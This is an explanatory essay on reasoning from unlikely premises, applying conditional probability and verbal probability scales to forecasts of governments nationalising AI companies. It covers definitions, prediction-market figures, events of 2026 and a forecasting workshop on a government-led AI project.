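# Reasoning from premises judged unlikely: how to frame and qualify conclusions about the nationalisation of AI

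## What it means to reason from an unlikely premise

Analysts write sentences such as "Nationalisation is unlikely, but if it happened, safety would improve" when they work out the consequences of an event they do not expect, in this case a government's takeover of the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This is ordinary practice. Engineers map the land that a dam failure would flood, and treasuries estimate what a default would cost, without predicting either event. But such a sentence is easy to misread, because it joins two separate claims and readers are tempted to add a third.

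The speaker claims that the premise, nationalisation, is unlikely, and that safety would improve if it happened. The second claim is conditional, so it does not imply that nationalisation will happen. Readers tend to add an overall judgement. Some will conclude that AI is on course to become safer, others that governments should take over the AI companies or at least prepare to. Any of these conclusions might be right, but none follows from the sentence, because each depends on things the speaker has not mentioned, such as what happens to safety if governments leave the companies alone.

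AI nationalisation is a good test of this kind of reasoning. Many people write about it, and many of them doubt that it will happen. How AI turns out also depends on many other things, such as how hard it is to make the systems safe and what rival states do, so a sound conclusion about nationalisation may still leave most of the outcome uncertain.

### A bet with a refund

Write N for nationalisation and X for the safety outcome, and let X be something that one could check, for instance that serious AI accidents become rarer over the next ten years. The conditional probability of X given N, written P(X|N), is the share of N's probability that falls on cases where X is also true:

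P(X|N) = P(X and N) / P(N)

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, tied this quantity to a bet. As Baratgin explains in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, a person who bets on "if N, then X" wins if both come true and loses if N comes true without X, and the bet is off if N does not happen. De Finetti gave the conditional statement itself the matching values of true, false and void, so it is void whenever its premise fails.

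The bet fixes the number. Suppose a ticket costs q dollars. It pays one dollar if N and X both happen and nothing if N happens without X, and the seller refunds the price if N does not happen. The buyer gains 1 − q with probability P(X and N) and loses q with probability P(N and not X), while the refund cases add nothing either way. The price is fair when

P(X and N) × (1 − q) = P(N and not X) × q

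Since P(X and N) and P(N and not X) add up to P(N), this gives q = P(X and N) / P(N), which is the ratio above. *Predictive distributions that mimic frequencies over a restricted subdomain* (Lad and Sanfilippo, 2019) also describes de Finetti's construction as the price of a contingent transaction. Somebody who thinks 80 cents is a fair price has a P(X|N) of 80 per cent.

Because of the refund, this price need not change with the probability of N. One analyst may give nationalisation a 30 per cent chance and another 1 per cent, and both may still think 80 cents fair. They disagree about how often such tickets would be refunded. So a low P(N) does not make P(X|N) false or uncertain. The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, imagined a race with ten horses, one of which had three legs. It is almost impossible for that horse to win, but if it does,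 the few people who backed it will almost certainly collect at very long odds.

Nor does a confident P(X|N) make N any likelier. An analyst might describe a nationalised laboratory in such detail, and argue so well for its safety, that P(X|N) climbs from 80 to 99 per cent. That moves probability around among the cases where nationalisation happens. It brings no new cases in. (There is an indirect route: if officials came to believe the argument, and cared about safety, they might be more inclined to nationalise. But that is a further claim about officials, and it needs its own evidence.)

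In practice, though, an improbable premise and a shaky conclusion often do go together. Rare events leave few records to learn from, and if N fails, the bet is refunded and nobody finds out whether 80 cents was a good price. An analyst of AI nationalisation may therefore never get the feedback that a weather forecaster gets every day. If P(X|N) is doubtful, the cause is thin evidence rather than the improbability of N, so an analyst who had good evidence about an improbable event could draw a firm conclusion.

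A bet also needs a rule for deciding when its condition has been met, and authors differ widely on what counts as nationalisation. It also matters whether one supposes that nationalisation came about in the ordinary course of events or that somebody simply decreed it, because only in the first case is the takeover evidence of what caused it.

### From the conditional conclusion to an overall judgement

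X can come about with nationalisation or without it. Adding up the two gives the overall probability:

P(X) = P(X|N) × P(N) + P(X|not N) × P(not N)

Suppose nationalisation has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and the probability that accidents become rarer is 80 per cent if it happens and 40 per cent if it does not. The overall probability that accidents become rarer, P(X), is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.44, or 44 per cent. The conditional conclusion is strong, but the improvement is still less likely than not overall.

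Of those 44 points, 36 come from the branch that the speaker never discussed. Raising P(X|N) to 100 per cent would lift the total only to 46, whereas a ten-point change in P(X|not N) would move it by nine. An analyst who thinks nationalisation unlikely and wants to know whether AI will become safer would therefore do better to study the case without nationalisation. Conditional probabilities place bounds on unconditional ones, as Lad and Sanfilippo note, but those bounds are far apart when the premise is unlikely.

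The same identity shows that the word "improve" is ambiguous. If P(X|N) stays at 80 per cent and P(X|not N) rises to 90 per cent, accidents would still probably become rarer after nationalisation, but they would be more likely to become rarer without it. "Safety would improve" can mean that safety would be better than it is today, or better than it would be if the companies stayed private. A reader who takes the remark as a point in favour of nationalisation needs the second comparison.

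### Forecasts, scenarios and arguments about what to do

A forecast states how likely an outcome is, such as a 10 per cent chance of nationalisation or the 44 per cent chance of fewer accidents. A scenario describes a course of events, such as a crisis, then an emergency law, then soldiers guarding the data centres. It may or may not come with a probability. Detail makes a scenario more vivid, but each added detail can only lower the chance that the whole scenario comes true. An argument about what to do also needs a list of options and a view of how much the various outcomes matter.

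*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes a case in which scenarios were used as a forecast. The International Whaling Commission allowed the Inuit of Alaska and Siberia to hunt a limited number of bowhead whales. To set a quota low enough for the stock to recover, it needed a cautious estimate of the replacement yield, the largest number of whales that hunters could take in a year without shrinking the population. Until 1991, its scientists ran a population model several times with high, central and low values for the unknown inputs, and treated the range of results as a rough prediction interval. That year the Commission's Scientific Committee rejected the method because the range had no probabilistic interpretation and could lead to decisions that were riskier than they seemed.

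Raftery and his colleagues replaced it with a method that put a probability distribution over the replacement yield, and the committee recommended the 5th percentile of that distribution as the ceiling for the quota. The forecast alone could not determine the right quota. A full decision analysis would also have had to weigh the harm to the stock from killing a whale against the benefit to an Inuit community, and the committee did not think its members could agree on the ratio, so it settled for limiting the risk of a decline to 5 per cent. The Commission, made up mostly of politicians and senior civil servants, then set a quota slightly below the ceiling, considering both the needs of the Inuit and the recovery of the whales.

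The probability that matters for nationalisation also depends on the decision. Suppose a contingency plan costs 1 million dollars to write and would save 50 million if a government took over the AI companies. At a 10 per cent chance of a takeover, the expected saving is 5 million, so the plan is worth writing. This is not a reason to want a takeover. Somebody deciding whether to campaign for one has little use for the 10 per cent figure, and needs to know how outcomes would differ with and without a takeover, and what other downsides it would have.

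### What "unlikely" means in numbers

All of this assumes that P(N) has a value, and "unlikely" is a poor way to state it. Kent ran into the same problem in 1951, when the office that wrote the US government's intelligence estimates called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65:35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

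He responded with a table that paired a few expressions with numbers, in which "unlikely" meant roughly one chance in four. He kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, hoping that the word alone would prompt readers to make contingency plans. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. For years his table had no official standing.

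The US intelligence agencies now have such a table in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments deal with analysts' training and an ombudsman's office, and ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in April 2026. The table below compares ICD 203's bands with Kent's and those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

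| Expression in ICD 203 | ICD 203 | Kent's nearest term | IPCC, same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | 2–12% | – |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | – | under 10% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | 20–40% | under 33% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | 40–60% | – |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | 63–87% | over 66% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | – | over 90% |
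| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | 87–99% | – |

The scales disagree most in the range that matters for an unlikely premise. A 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" under ICD 203, the American intelligence standard, but too high to count as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale for climate science. A 3 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, whose categories overlap, but "remote" under ICD 203. The 10 per cent in the worked example above is "very unlikely" under ICD 203.

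ODNI's directive also covers the other parts of the sentence about nationalisation. It defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument. Analysts must state any assumption their argument depends on and explain how their judgement would change if it is wrong. They must not let a policy preference influence the analysis. The directive separates likelihood, which describes the event, from confidence, which describes the evidence and logic behind the assessment, and bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. This distinction is useful for conditional conclusions, because an analyst can put P(X|N) at 80 per cent and have low confidence in the figure.

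Analysts may rarely use the scale in practice. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote and edited used it. He thinks seven bands are too fine and proposes four. This is one person's recollection, but experiments with readers also give reason to doubt that an official table is enough.

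Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports containing words such as "unlikely" and "very likely", and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. They scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the official band by the combined span of the two ranges. For example, a reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15 per cent, when the official band was 5–20, scored 10 out of 19, or 53 per cent. With the words alone, the average score was 32 per cent. A link to the official table raised the average only to 39 per cent, and fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked on it. Printing the numbers in brackets after the word raised the average to 66 per cent.

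Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought the scoring was too harsh because it penalised readers whose range was narrower than the official band but entirely within it. On their more lenient measure, agreement was 51 per cent without the numbers and 82 per cent with them in brackets, so the size of the problem depends on how agreement is scored. In both analyses, however, "unlikely" was the worst understood of the four expressions tested.

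People vary widely in how they interpret "unlikely", even though their average estimates fall inside the official band. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, participants put the word at 29 per cent on average when they read it in a sentence, and at 22 per cent when they saw it alone. But their individual best estimates for the word in a sentence had a standard deviation of about 21 points, against 13 for "likely". An analyst who drafts or summarises with a language model still faces this difficulty. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models on eleven such expressions and found that most of them gave "unlikely" a higher number than people do.

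The word "unlikely" also directs attention to reasons an event will not happen, and a table matching words to numbers does not correct this. According to *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, a paper accepted for publication in 2025, "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because" prompts readers to complete the sentence with reasons against a flood. "There is a small chance of nationalisation" and "nationalisation is unlikely" might both mean 25 per cent, but a reader of the second is more likely to think about why it will not happen, and perhaps to skip what follows "but if it happened".

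In the worked example, the vagueness of "unlikely" carries over into the overall judgement. With P(X|N) at 80 per cent and P(X|not N) at 40 per cent, the overall probability that accidents become rarer is 48 per cent if the premise is at the bottom of the official "unlikely" band (20 per cent), and 58 per cent if it is at the top (45 per cent). A reader used to the IPCC's scale might have 5 per cent in mind and arrive at 42 per cent. Readers can therefore accept the same conditional conclusion and the same description of the premise, but disagree about whether AI will probably become safer.

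## What counts as nationalising an AI company, and how likely it is

The claim "nationalisation is unlikely" is ambiguous even with a number in place of "unlikely", because authors use "nationalisation" for very different events. In the usual sense, a state nationalises a company by taking ownership of it, as the United States did in 2009 when it took a majority of the shares in General Motors. But a government can also control what a company builds and whom it sells to without owning it, through licences, contracts or officials on the board. Writers on AI policy call state ownership hard nationalisation, and substantial control without ownership soft nationalisation. Someone can consistently think that soft nationalisation is almost certain even though hard nationalisation is extremely unlikely.

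### Control without ownership

The term "soft nationalisation" entered the AI debate in 2024, when AI governance researchers disputed a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to gather the leading AI work into one national project modelled on the Manhattan Project. The researchers thought such consolidation was legally, politically and practically unlikely. They expected officials to take control gradually as national security worries grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

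One of their reasons was political. Since the 1980s American policymakers have tended to believe that private competition produces more innovation than government management, and an official who believes this will expect the country to lose its lead in AI after a takeover. Another reason was the companies' size. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than 1 trillion dollars at the time, and the chipmaker Nvidia about 3 trillion, so it was hard to see how a government could pay for them or overcome their shareholders' resistance. Buying only the AI laboratories would cost less, but Google and the others have built their long-term plans around them. Finally, the researchers argued that ownership was unnecessary, because a takeover would add little but expense if a licensing rule or a seat on the board gave the government what it wanted.

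One critic replied that these reasons treat AI as an ordinary industry. The critic argued that officials would find the money and the legal route if they became convinced that AI was about to surpass human abilities altogether and that this would decide the future of civilisation. The researchers answered that officials probably want only certain kinds of control, such as over weapons, cyber operations and China's access to the technology, and can get these without taking ownership. They also expected governments to spend two to five years trying milder measures first.

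Both sides could be right. The probability of hard nationalisation then depends on how likely officials are to become that alarmed, and how likely they would then be to find milder measures inadequate. Suppose an analyst gives extreme alarm a 30 per cent chance by some date, and thinks one alarmed government in three would take ownership. If an unalarmed government never would, hard nationalisation has a 10 per cent chance. Another analyst could agree about every legal and financial obstacle but put the two figures at 60 per cent and two in three, and so arrive at 40 per cent.

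The researchers listed thirteen groups of policy levers, which they did not recommend but thought the government might use. The table condenses them.

| Area | Milder levers | Stronger levers |
|---|---|---|
| Management | monitoring, inspections, permanent government liaisons | board seats, federal approval of executives, merger into a federal agency |
| Operations | reporting of large training runs, customers and computing power | licences for training and use, research bans, state ownership of computing clusters |
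| Security | clearances for staff, cybersecurity rules, outside audits | classified research, limits on travel, a federal off-switch, conscription of key staff |
| Finance | special taxes, capped or shared profits, minority stakes of 10–25% | "golden" shares with a veto, majority ownership, full buyout |

A majority stake or a buyout is hard nationalisation on any definition, but it is less clear where soft nationalisation begins. Readers objected that contracts and monitoring are part of the normal regulation of many industries, and the researchers conceded that "soft nationalisation" is a poor name for some of these measures on their own. If any one lever in the table is enough, soft nationalisation is close to certain, and predicting it is almost uninformative.

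A reply from 2025 argued that even these levers may be more than the government needs. A few officials could visit the leading laboratories, say that their superiors would like to follow progress, and add that they hope the arrangement never has to become official. On this view, existing laws on exporting military technology are broad enough that a company would be unwise to refuse. Its writer admitted having no expertise in government or law, so the legal claim deserves caution. Still, informal control might leave no document to check, so a forecast that relies on public records could miss it.

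*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, describes an American path much like the one the researchers had expected. The government first demands information about new models, then requires permission for some training runs and releases, and then ties the laboratories into classified military work. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or there is a crisis. Possible triggers include a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough. The article concludes that hard nationalisation is a crisis option and that soft nationalisation "is already underway", so as it uses the term, the probability of soft nationalisation in the United States is already 100 per cent.

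### What the forecasting questions count

Forecasting sites have to be stricter, because somebody must eventually decide who was right. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gives detailed criteria for both kinds. (On Manifold people bet with play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability.) For hard nationalisation, the US government must acquire majority ownership with voting rights, or exercise comprehensive control. As an example of comprehensive control, the rules give a company for which most of these hold:

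- All its staff are federal employees with security clearances.
- The government appoints or approves its executives.
- Its research is classified and belongs to the government.
- The government is the only legal distributor of its products.

Soft nationalisation requires government control in at least two of three categories (management, operations and finance), and one condition is enough for each category. Permanent liaisons with broad oversight authority would meet the management requirement, as would two voting board seats. Licences for large training runs or mandatory clearances for some researchers would meet the operations requirement. For finance, the government would need a veto share, more than 25 per cent of the voting shares, or a cap on private investors' profits. A company could therefore count as softly nationalised because some of its researchers need clearances and its investors'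 profits are capped, even if the government has no say over how safe its models are.

In September 2025 the market gave a 78 per cent chance that at least one leading AI company would meet the soft criteria by the start of 2030, and a 47 per cent chance for the hard criteria. The prices for hard nationalisation of individual companies were much lower, at 19 per cent for Google DeepMind, 21 for OpenAI, 25 for Anthropic and 30 for xAI. Part of the difference arises because a takeover of any one firm is enough for the broader question, which also covers unnamed firms whose models pass certain thresholds of size and cost.

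The rules count every hard nationalisation as a soft one too, so the hard kind can never be the more probable of the two. If 78 per cent covers all the cases and 47 per cent the hard ones, the prices imply that a government that goes as far as soft nationalisation of some company has a 60 per cent chance (47/78) of also reaching the hard kind, for that company or another. That is hard to reconcile with ownership as a last resort. The more likely explanation for the prices is that only nine people had traded. Metaculus, where people submit probabilities directly, uses the same pair of terms in *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024). Its figures were 75 and 40 per cent in November 2025, but they came from two forecasters, and only one more had joined by June 2026, so the agreement between the two sites is weak evidence that either set of figures is accurate.

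More people have answered a simpler Metaculus question, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). It concerns "control" of a company or project by the end of 2028, a year earlier than the deadline in the pair above. The forecast was 20 per cent in November 2025, with 82 forecasters, and had risen to 23 per cent by 4 June 2026, with 111.

The Manifold prediction market *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* defines "control" broadly, as dominant managerial authority over the company or its most important technologies. A board with a majority of serving officials would count, as would a forced shutdown, or credible reports that officials consistently steer the chief executive's major decisions or that an agency has seized or copied OpenAI's models. Government contracts, voluntary cooperation and an FBI raid would not count. In February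 2026 the market probability was 21 per cent, with 88 traders.

That is also the price nine traders had put on hard nationalisation of OpenAI a few months earlier, but the events are different. If the National Security Agency copied one of OpenAI's models and left the company alone, bets on control would win and bets on hard nationalisation would lose.

Other questions define the event differently. On Kalshi, people bet real money on whether the government will take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded a price of 37 per cent on 18 March, and Octagon AI recorded 40 per cent in June. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) covers a narrower power, a veto over the release of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*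 covers either "ownership or control" of a major laboratory. In Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, control includes the power to override the company's leadership on core decisions about its models.

| Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of figure | Participants | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal veto over releases of frontier AI | before 2028 | 10% | June 2025 | 18 | Metaculus |
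| Functional control of Anthropic | end of 2027 | 14% | April 2026 | 4 | Manifold |
| Control of OpenAI or its major technologies | before 2030 | 21% | February 2026 | 88 | Manifold |
| Control of any US AI company or project | before 2029 | 23% | June 2026 | 111 | Metaculus |
| Ownership or control of a major laboratory | before 2029 | 23% | September 2025 | 9 | Manifold |
| Operational control of any private AI company or project | before 2030 | 40% | June 2026 | 419 contracts traded | Kalshi, via Octagon AI |
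| Hard nationalisation of any frontier company | before 2030 | 47% | September 2025 | 9 | Manifold |
| Soft nationalisation of any frontier company | before 2030 | 78% | September 2025 | 9 | Manifold |

On the US intelligence community's probability scale, the rows run from "very unlikely" at the top to "likely" at the bottom. An author could cite any row as "the chance that the government takes over AI".

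Only the figures with 111 and 88 participants deserve much weight. A Kalshi contract pays one dollar, so 419 of them can pay out at most 419 dollars in total, and few people will study a question closely for a share of that. In April the price fell nine points and regained them two days later. The veto question is more than a year old. Some older play-money prices are hard to reconcile. In a list from February 2025, the Manifold price was 42 per cent for the nationalisation of a top American laboratory by 2030. It was only three points higher, at 45 per cent, for the nationalisation of any frontier laboratory by the United States or Britain by 2035, although that question allowed five more years and included a second country.

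The choice of deadline also matters, though its effect is hard to isolate. If Metaculus and Kalshi used the same definition of control and both figures were right, the chance would rise from 23 per cent by the end of 2028 to 40 per cent by the end of 2029. This would require a government that had not acted before 2029 to have a 22 per cent chance of acting during that year, compared with roughly 10 per cent a year until then. Somebody who expects AI to become alarming quickly might accept that increase, but differences in wording and a thin market would explain the gap equally well.

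### The events of 2026 under these definitions

Early in 2026 the Pentagon got into a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As the Cairo Review article recounts, Anthropic had already put Claude into classified government systems but refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, and reportedly suggested that it would let him force the company to hand over its technology on whatever terms the Pentagon wanted.

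Such a seizure would have been a serious exercise of state power, but it would not have met Manifold's criteria for hard nationalisation, because Anthropic would have kept its shareholders, staff and customers. If the target had been OpenAI, the seizure would have met the criteria for the question about control of OpenAI, for which taking the technology is enough. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label could hurt the company's business but gave the government no authority inside the company, so none of the definitions covers it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, one market's estimate of Anthropic's value at its initial public offering fell in response from about 550 to 475 billion dollars, then recovered within a day or two, partly because the company seemed likely to win on appeal.

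Use of the Defense Production Act is a bad marker of nationalisation. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Act to make AI developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. One question in Manifold's list from February 2025 was whether OpenAI would "be nationalized or have the Defense Production Act applied to it". This covers both a reporting duty and a state takeover, so the market's probability of 31 per cent cannot be split between the two.

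In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes Trump as wanting to make the public "a partnership in this revolution". Commentators disagreed about whether to call this nationalisation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) used the word in its headline. The Cairo Review article described a move towards treating laboratories as national infrastructure "without yet crossing into nationalization".

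Under Manifold's rules, whether a stake counts towards nationalisation depends on the terms of the shares. A 20 per cent stake with ordinary votes would not count, nor would a non-voting stake of any size, unless it brought compulsory profit-sharing. A single golden share with a veto over major decisions would satisfy the finance category, and meeting one condition from another category as well would then qualify as soft nationalisation. In late November, Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* still described non-voting public shares and golden shares as things people were advocating.

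Also in June, an executive order rejected licensing and set up a voluntary route for companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Because the route is voluntary, it meets none of the criteria. But the Cairo Review article reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and regular consultation before a launch, regardless of the order's terms. This is close to the informal influence described in the 2025 reply, and a forecaster who waits for a formal licensing rule would miss it.

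Soon afterwards the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, because it believed it knew of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Officials had in effect overruled Anthropic on the release of its own product. A trader could argue that this was already "functional control" of the company, since the rules of that bet mention the power to override leadership on deployment. Another trader could answer that one temporary order is not a standing power. The order was not a formal veto of the kind in the 10 per cent question, because no law or rule had created one. Both traders could know every fact of the case and still disagree about what "functional control" means.

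On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report from 2 December, notes that no new laws or real enforcement had followed. By then the companies wanted more than self-regulation. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested mandatory risk assessments, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, and a government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot.

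Amodei's plan might meet Manifold's criteria for soft nationalisation if Congress adopted it. Embedded evaluators would count under the management category if they were permanent government staff with broad authority, and a power to block training would count under the operations category if it took the form of a licence. Few people would call such a law nationalisation, and Sacks objected to the plan as a gift to the companies concerned. A forecaster who gives soft nationalisation a high probability may be predicting a law like this, which readers would call regulation.

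So by early December 2026 the United States had not nationalised an AI company in the hard sense, and none of these events clearly met the two-category test for soft nationalisation. But an author who counts pressure, early access and improvised restrictions could just as reasonably say that soft nationalisation had begun.

### Reasons for and against

People who want the state to take over AI companies have said little about how likely this is, and they do not need to. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) recommend nationalisation on the condition that investors turn away from the two companies. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic each began as a safeguard against reckless corporate development and that market incentives then co-opted both. They argue that publicly owned models could serve democratic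 values instead of profits, and that the United States has a long history of fostering technology for the public good, from space to telecommunications. Somebody can accept all of this and still expect investors to stay enthusiastic.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) sets no such condition. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction and does not trust oligarchs to hold it when other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake.

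Adam Thierer opposes these demands in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for central management or even public ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth, and he warns against treating AI as the exception. Neither his warning nor Ackerman's alarm shows whether the calls will succeed this time. Whether a single project would be safer than several competing ones is a separate question, and it arises for private projects as much as for public ones.

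An author who favours nationalisation has a motive to describe it as realistic. An opponent may prefer to call it far-fetched, or to apply the word to modest regulation in order to discredit that regulation. These motives are another reason to define nationalisation before giving its probability.

### Which nationalisation, by when, and as of what date

In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, remarked that nationalisation did not seem "super likely". That remark is compatible with almost every row of the table of forecasts. If he meant state ownership of OpenAI, he roughly agreed with the traders who put it at 21 per cent, but if he meant any substantial government control over any leading company, he disagreed with traders who put it at 78 per cent, though there were only nine of them.

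An author who relies on an unlikely premise can avoid this by saying which government would take control of which companies, how much control it would take at a minimum, and before what date. For example, a reader can check the claim that "the United States is unlikely to acquire a majority of the shares in any leading AI company before 2030". Naming the government matters because, according to the Cairo Review article, China has so many ways of steering private firms that it has less need to seize them. A low probability of Chinese state ownership would therefore be little evidence of who controls those firms.

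The date of the author's judgement also matters. The 23 per cent on Metaculus dates from the day before Trump named the three companies, and before the dispute over Fable 5. Those events might have raised the figure, or they might have lowered it by persuading forecasters that a government which gets its way informally has less reason to take formal control. An author who quoted the figure in December without its date would be presenting a judgement made before either event.

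A loose premise also spoils the arithmetic that leads from a conditional conclusion to an overall judgement. Suppose that serious AI accidents have an 80 per cent chance of becoming rarer under state ownership, 45 per cent under soft nationalisation alone, and 40 per cent under neither. Suppose too that ownership has a 10 per cent chance, soft nationalisation alone 50 per cent, and neither 40 per cent. The overall probability that accidents become rarer is then

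0.8 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.465

or about 47 per cent. Now let an author derive the 80 per cent by thinking about state ownership, look up the chance of "nationalisation", and find the 60 per cent that covers both kinds. The sum becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. The author has overstated the chance of improvement by more than 17 points, although each number was correct for the event it described.

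A forecast's deadline can be an event instead of a calendar date. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that participants in a forecasting workshop gave a 34 per cent chance that a project led by the US government would be the first to develop an AI system of a specified capability, whenever that happens. This figure is not directly comparable with the others in the table, because people who expect such a system in 2028 would be forecasting the behaviour of a very different government from those who expect it in 2045.

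## A forecasting workshop on a government-led AI project

People who forecast nationalisation on Manifold or Metaculus need not explain their forecasts, and two people may read the same question differently. In 2025 Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used a more careful method for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. They held a three-hour online workshop with eleven people, where they went through the definitions, presented historical precedents and collected the participants' reasons along with their forecasts.

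The forecasters gave, on average, a 34 per cent chance of a government-led project. This figure applies only if the AI system in question first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, so it does not cover a system first built in 2045, or in China. Other figures in the study depend on this and further assumptions.

### What the participants had to predict

The workshop needed a threshold that somebody could in principle check. Anderson-Samways and Delaney chose an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of model, and called it AIR-10. Faster engineering of large training runs and better chips do not count. They also described an experiment that could settle whether a system qualifies. Randomly chosen research teams would work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, while others would work for one week with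 the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which team had produced which. If nobody runs this experiment, a panel of experts would have to decide from the available evidence.

In this study, a project is government-led if the US government decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model, acquires the finished model, and is free to deploy it as it sees fit. A company may do the daily work and even keep a copy of the model.

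The study gives two examples that would not count as government-led projects. In the first, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but does not, and the company releases the model itself without the government ever acquiring it. In the second, a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with certain military capabilities, but officials have no say during training. A combination of the two arrangements could count, so a project might be government-led even if the state owned no part of the company.

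The main question began "Imagine that AIR-10 is first developed in the US by December 31st, 2035." It then asked participants for the probability that the system would be "built and acquired via a USG-led project" (USG is the US government). A follow-up question used the same opening assumption and divided the government-led cases into five subforms.

The last question was how likely it was that the project would be "primarily controlled by the Department of Defense or a member of the Intelligence Community", conditional on "a USG-led project building and acquiring the first AIR-10 system" by the same date. Primary control meant making most of the decisions about starting, stopping and deploying. The project would therefore count as under military control if defence officials made most of those decisions, even if Congress authorised it and the Department of Energy supplied the computers.

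### The workshop step by step

Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. Between them, the policy experts had worked at the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory, the public-sector divisions of two AI companies, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

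The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, whose initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a variant of the Delphi method, an older procedure in which experts give estimates, see what the others think and estimate again. IDEA does not require them to reach a consensus, which on a question like this would probably have been a false one. The session went as follows:

1. A professional forecaster trained the participants, mainly for the benefit of the policy experts, who were new to forecasting.
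2. The organisers clarified the definitions and went through borderline cases.
3. Each participant privately entered forecasts and reasons in an app.
4. The app revealed everybody's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, and participants could revise their own.
5. The organisers presented data on 35 past American innovations, and participants could revise again.
6. A facilitator from the RAND Corporation led a discussion of the disagreements.
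7. Participants entered their final forecasts, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney later averaged.

The 35 cases served as reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble the one in question in some relevant way. For each class, the organisers worked out how often the US government led the project under the study's definition. They left out technologies that came wholly or partly from other countries, such as the steam engine and the Human Genome Project.

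| Reference class | What the cases have in common | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | many uses across the economy | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | a serious field was explicitly trying to build them | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | both beneficial and harmful applications | 57% |
| Megaprojects | cost more than 0.1% of US GDP at the time | 78% |
| Historical AI developments | influential, much-cited American AI models | 23% |

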